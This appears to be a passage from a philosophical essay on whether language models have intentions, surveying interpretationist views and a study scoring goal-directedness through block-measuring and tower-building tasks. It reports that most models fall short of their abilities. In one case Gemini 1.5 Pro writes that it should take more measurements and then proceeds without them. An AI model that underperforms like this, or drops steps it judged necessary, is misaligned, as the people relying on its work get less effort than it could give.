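Interpretationists would say that this comparison relies too much on what is inside the network. In a 2024 paper, Lederman and Mahowald describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They point out that this doesn't require consciousness or intelligence and would allow very simple creatures to have such attitudes. An interpretationist could therefore infer an intention from fallback behaviour without examining the network's internals, if an intention explained the behaviour better than a habit did. Probes would still help predict what the network will do in new situations.

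In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) also give priority to behaviour, arguing that matching inner representations or circuits with beliefs, desires and intentions is too fragile on its own. This objection applies less to the Sokoban research than to most, because the researchers identified the routes by the moves that followed and then confirmed them by changing the moves. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider both inner representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. On their approach, finding a prepared rhyme would answer only part of the question.

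Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention, which it can't plausibly have. The rhyming experiment doesn't refute this. Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku intended to end its line with "rabbit", it may not have meant anything by the word, just as a child can plan a rhyme in a language she doesn't understand.

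Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks which actions a model's outputs are, if they are intentional actions. A person who produced them would presumably want to be cooperative. Claude 3.5 Haiku might be trying to please whoever asked for the poem, to complete a rhyme, or only to continue the text in a likely way. All three aims would usually lead to "rabbit", so an interpretationist would have to look at cases where they lead to different words.

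### Measuring whether models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied models' behaviour in simple building tasks. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They turn the comparison between what an agent does and the best it could do into a score, on which random choices get 0:

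(actual result − random result) / (best result with those abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, and random choices average 15 cm. If its skill at measuring would let it average 17 cm but it averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice. A model that measures poorly but makes full use of the skill it has scores 1.

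The researchers tested two Claude models from Anthropic (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet), three GPT models from OpenAI (4o, 4 Turbo and 3.5 Turbo) and three Gemini models from Google DeepMind (2.0 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash). The models could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, and most models fell short. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task.

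In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Two of its blocks had come out at 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference far smaller than the likely error of about 1 cm in each. A person who did this would violate Bratman's demand for means-end coherence, since she would be skipping measurements she thought necessary. (The "probably" gives the model some excuse.)

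Another task directly tests whether a model will repair its work. The researchers told a model to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild it or give up. Except among the Gemini models, models' tendency to rebuild roughly matched their goal-directedness on the main tasks. This is useful evidence that rebuilding reflects something more general than a response to fallen towers. But a model that gives up may not be indifferent to the tower, since training may also have given it the aim of finishing promptly or keeping its answers short.

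Rebuilding a tower needn't show a goal either. Everitt and colleagues warn that some models get stuck in loops when they have to produce the same output repeatedly, so a model that takes many measurements may be acting out of habit rather than diligence. Rebuilding the same tower could have the same cause. One way to check, based on the devaluation test for rats, is to tell the model halfway through that nobody needs the tower any more. The researchers did something similar when they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", and it did worse at choosing the tallest blocks. That suggests its measuring wasn't pure habit, although it may have been obeying what sounded like an instruction to make less effort.

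*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of this kind with probes. The researchers changed an agent's surroundings in controlled ways and tried to read information about the goal from its activity before and after it reasoned. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult. However, irrelevant cues that looked like goals could affect its behaviour, which a test with only one possible goal in view would not have shown.
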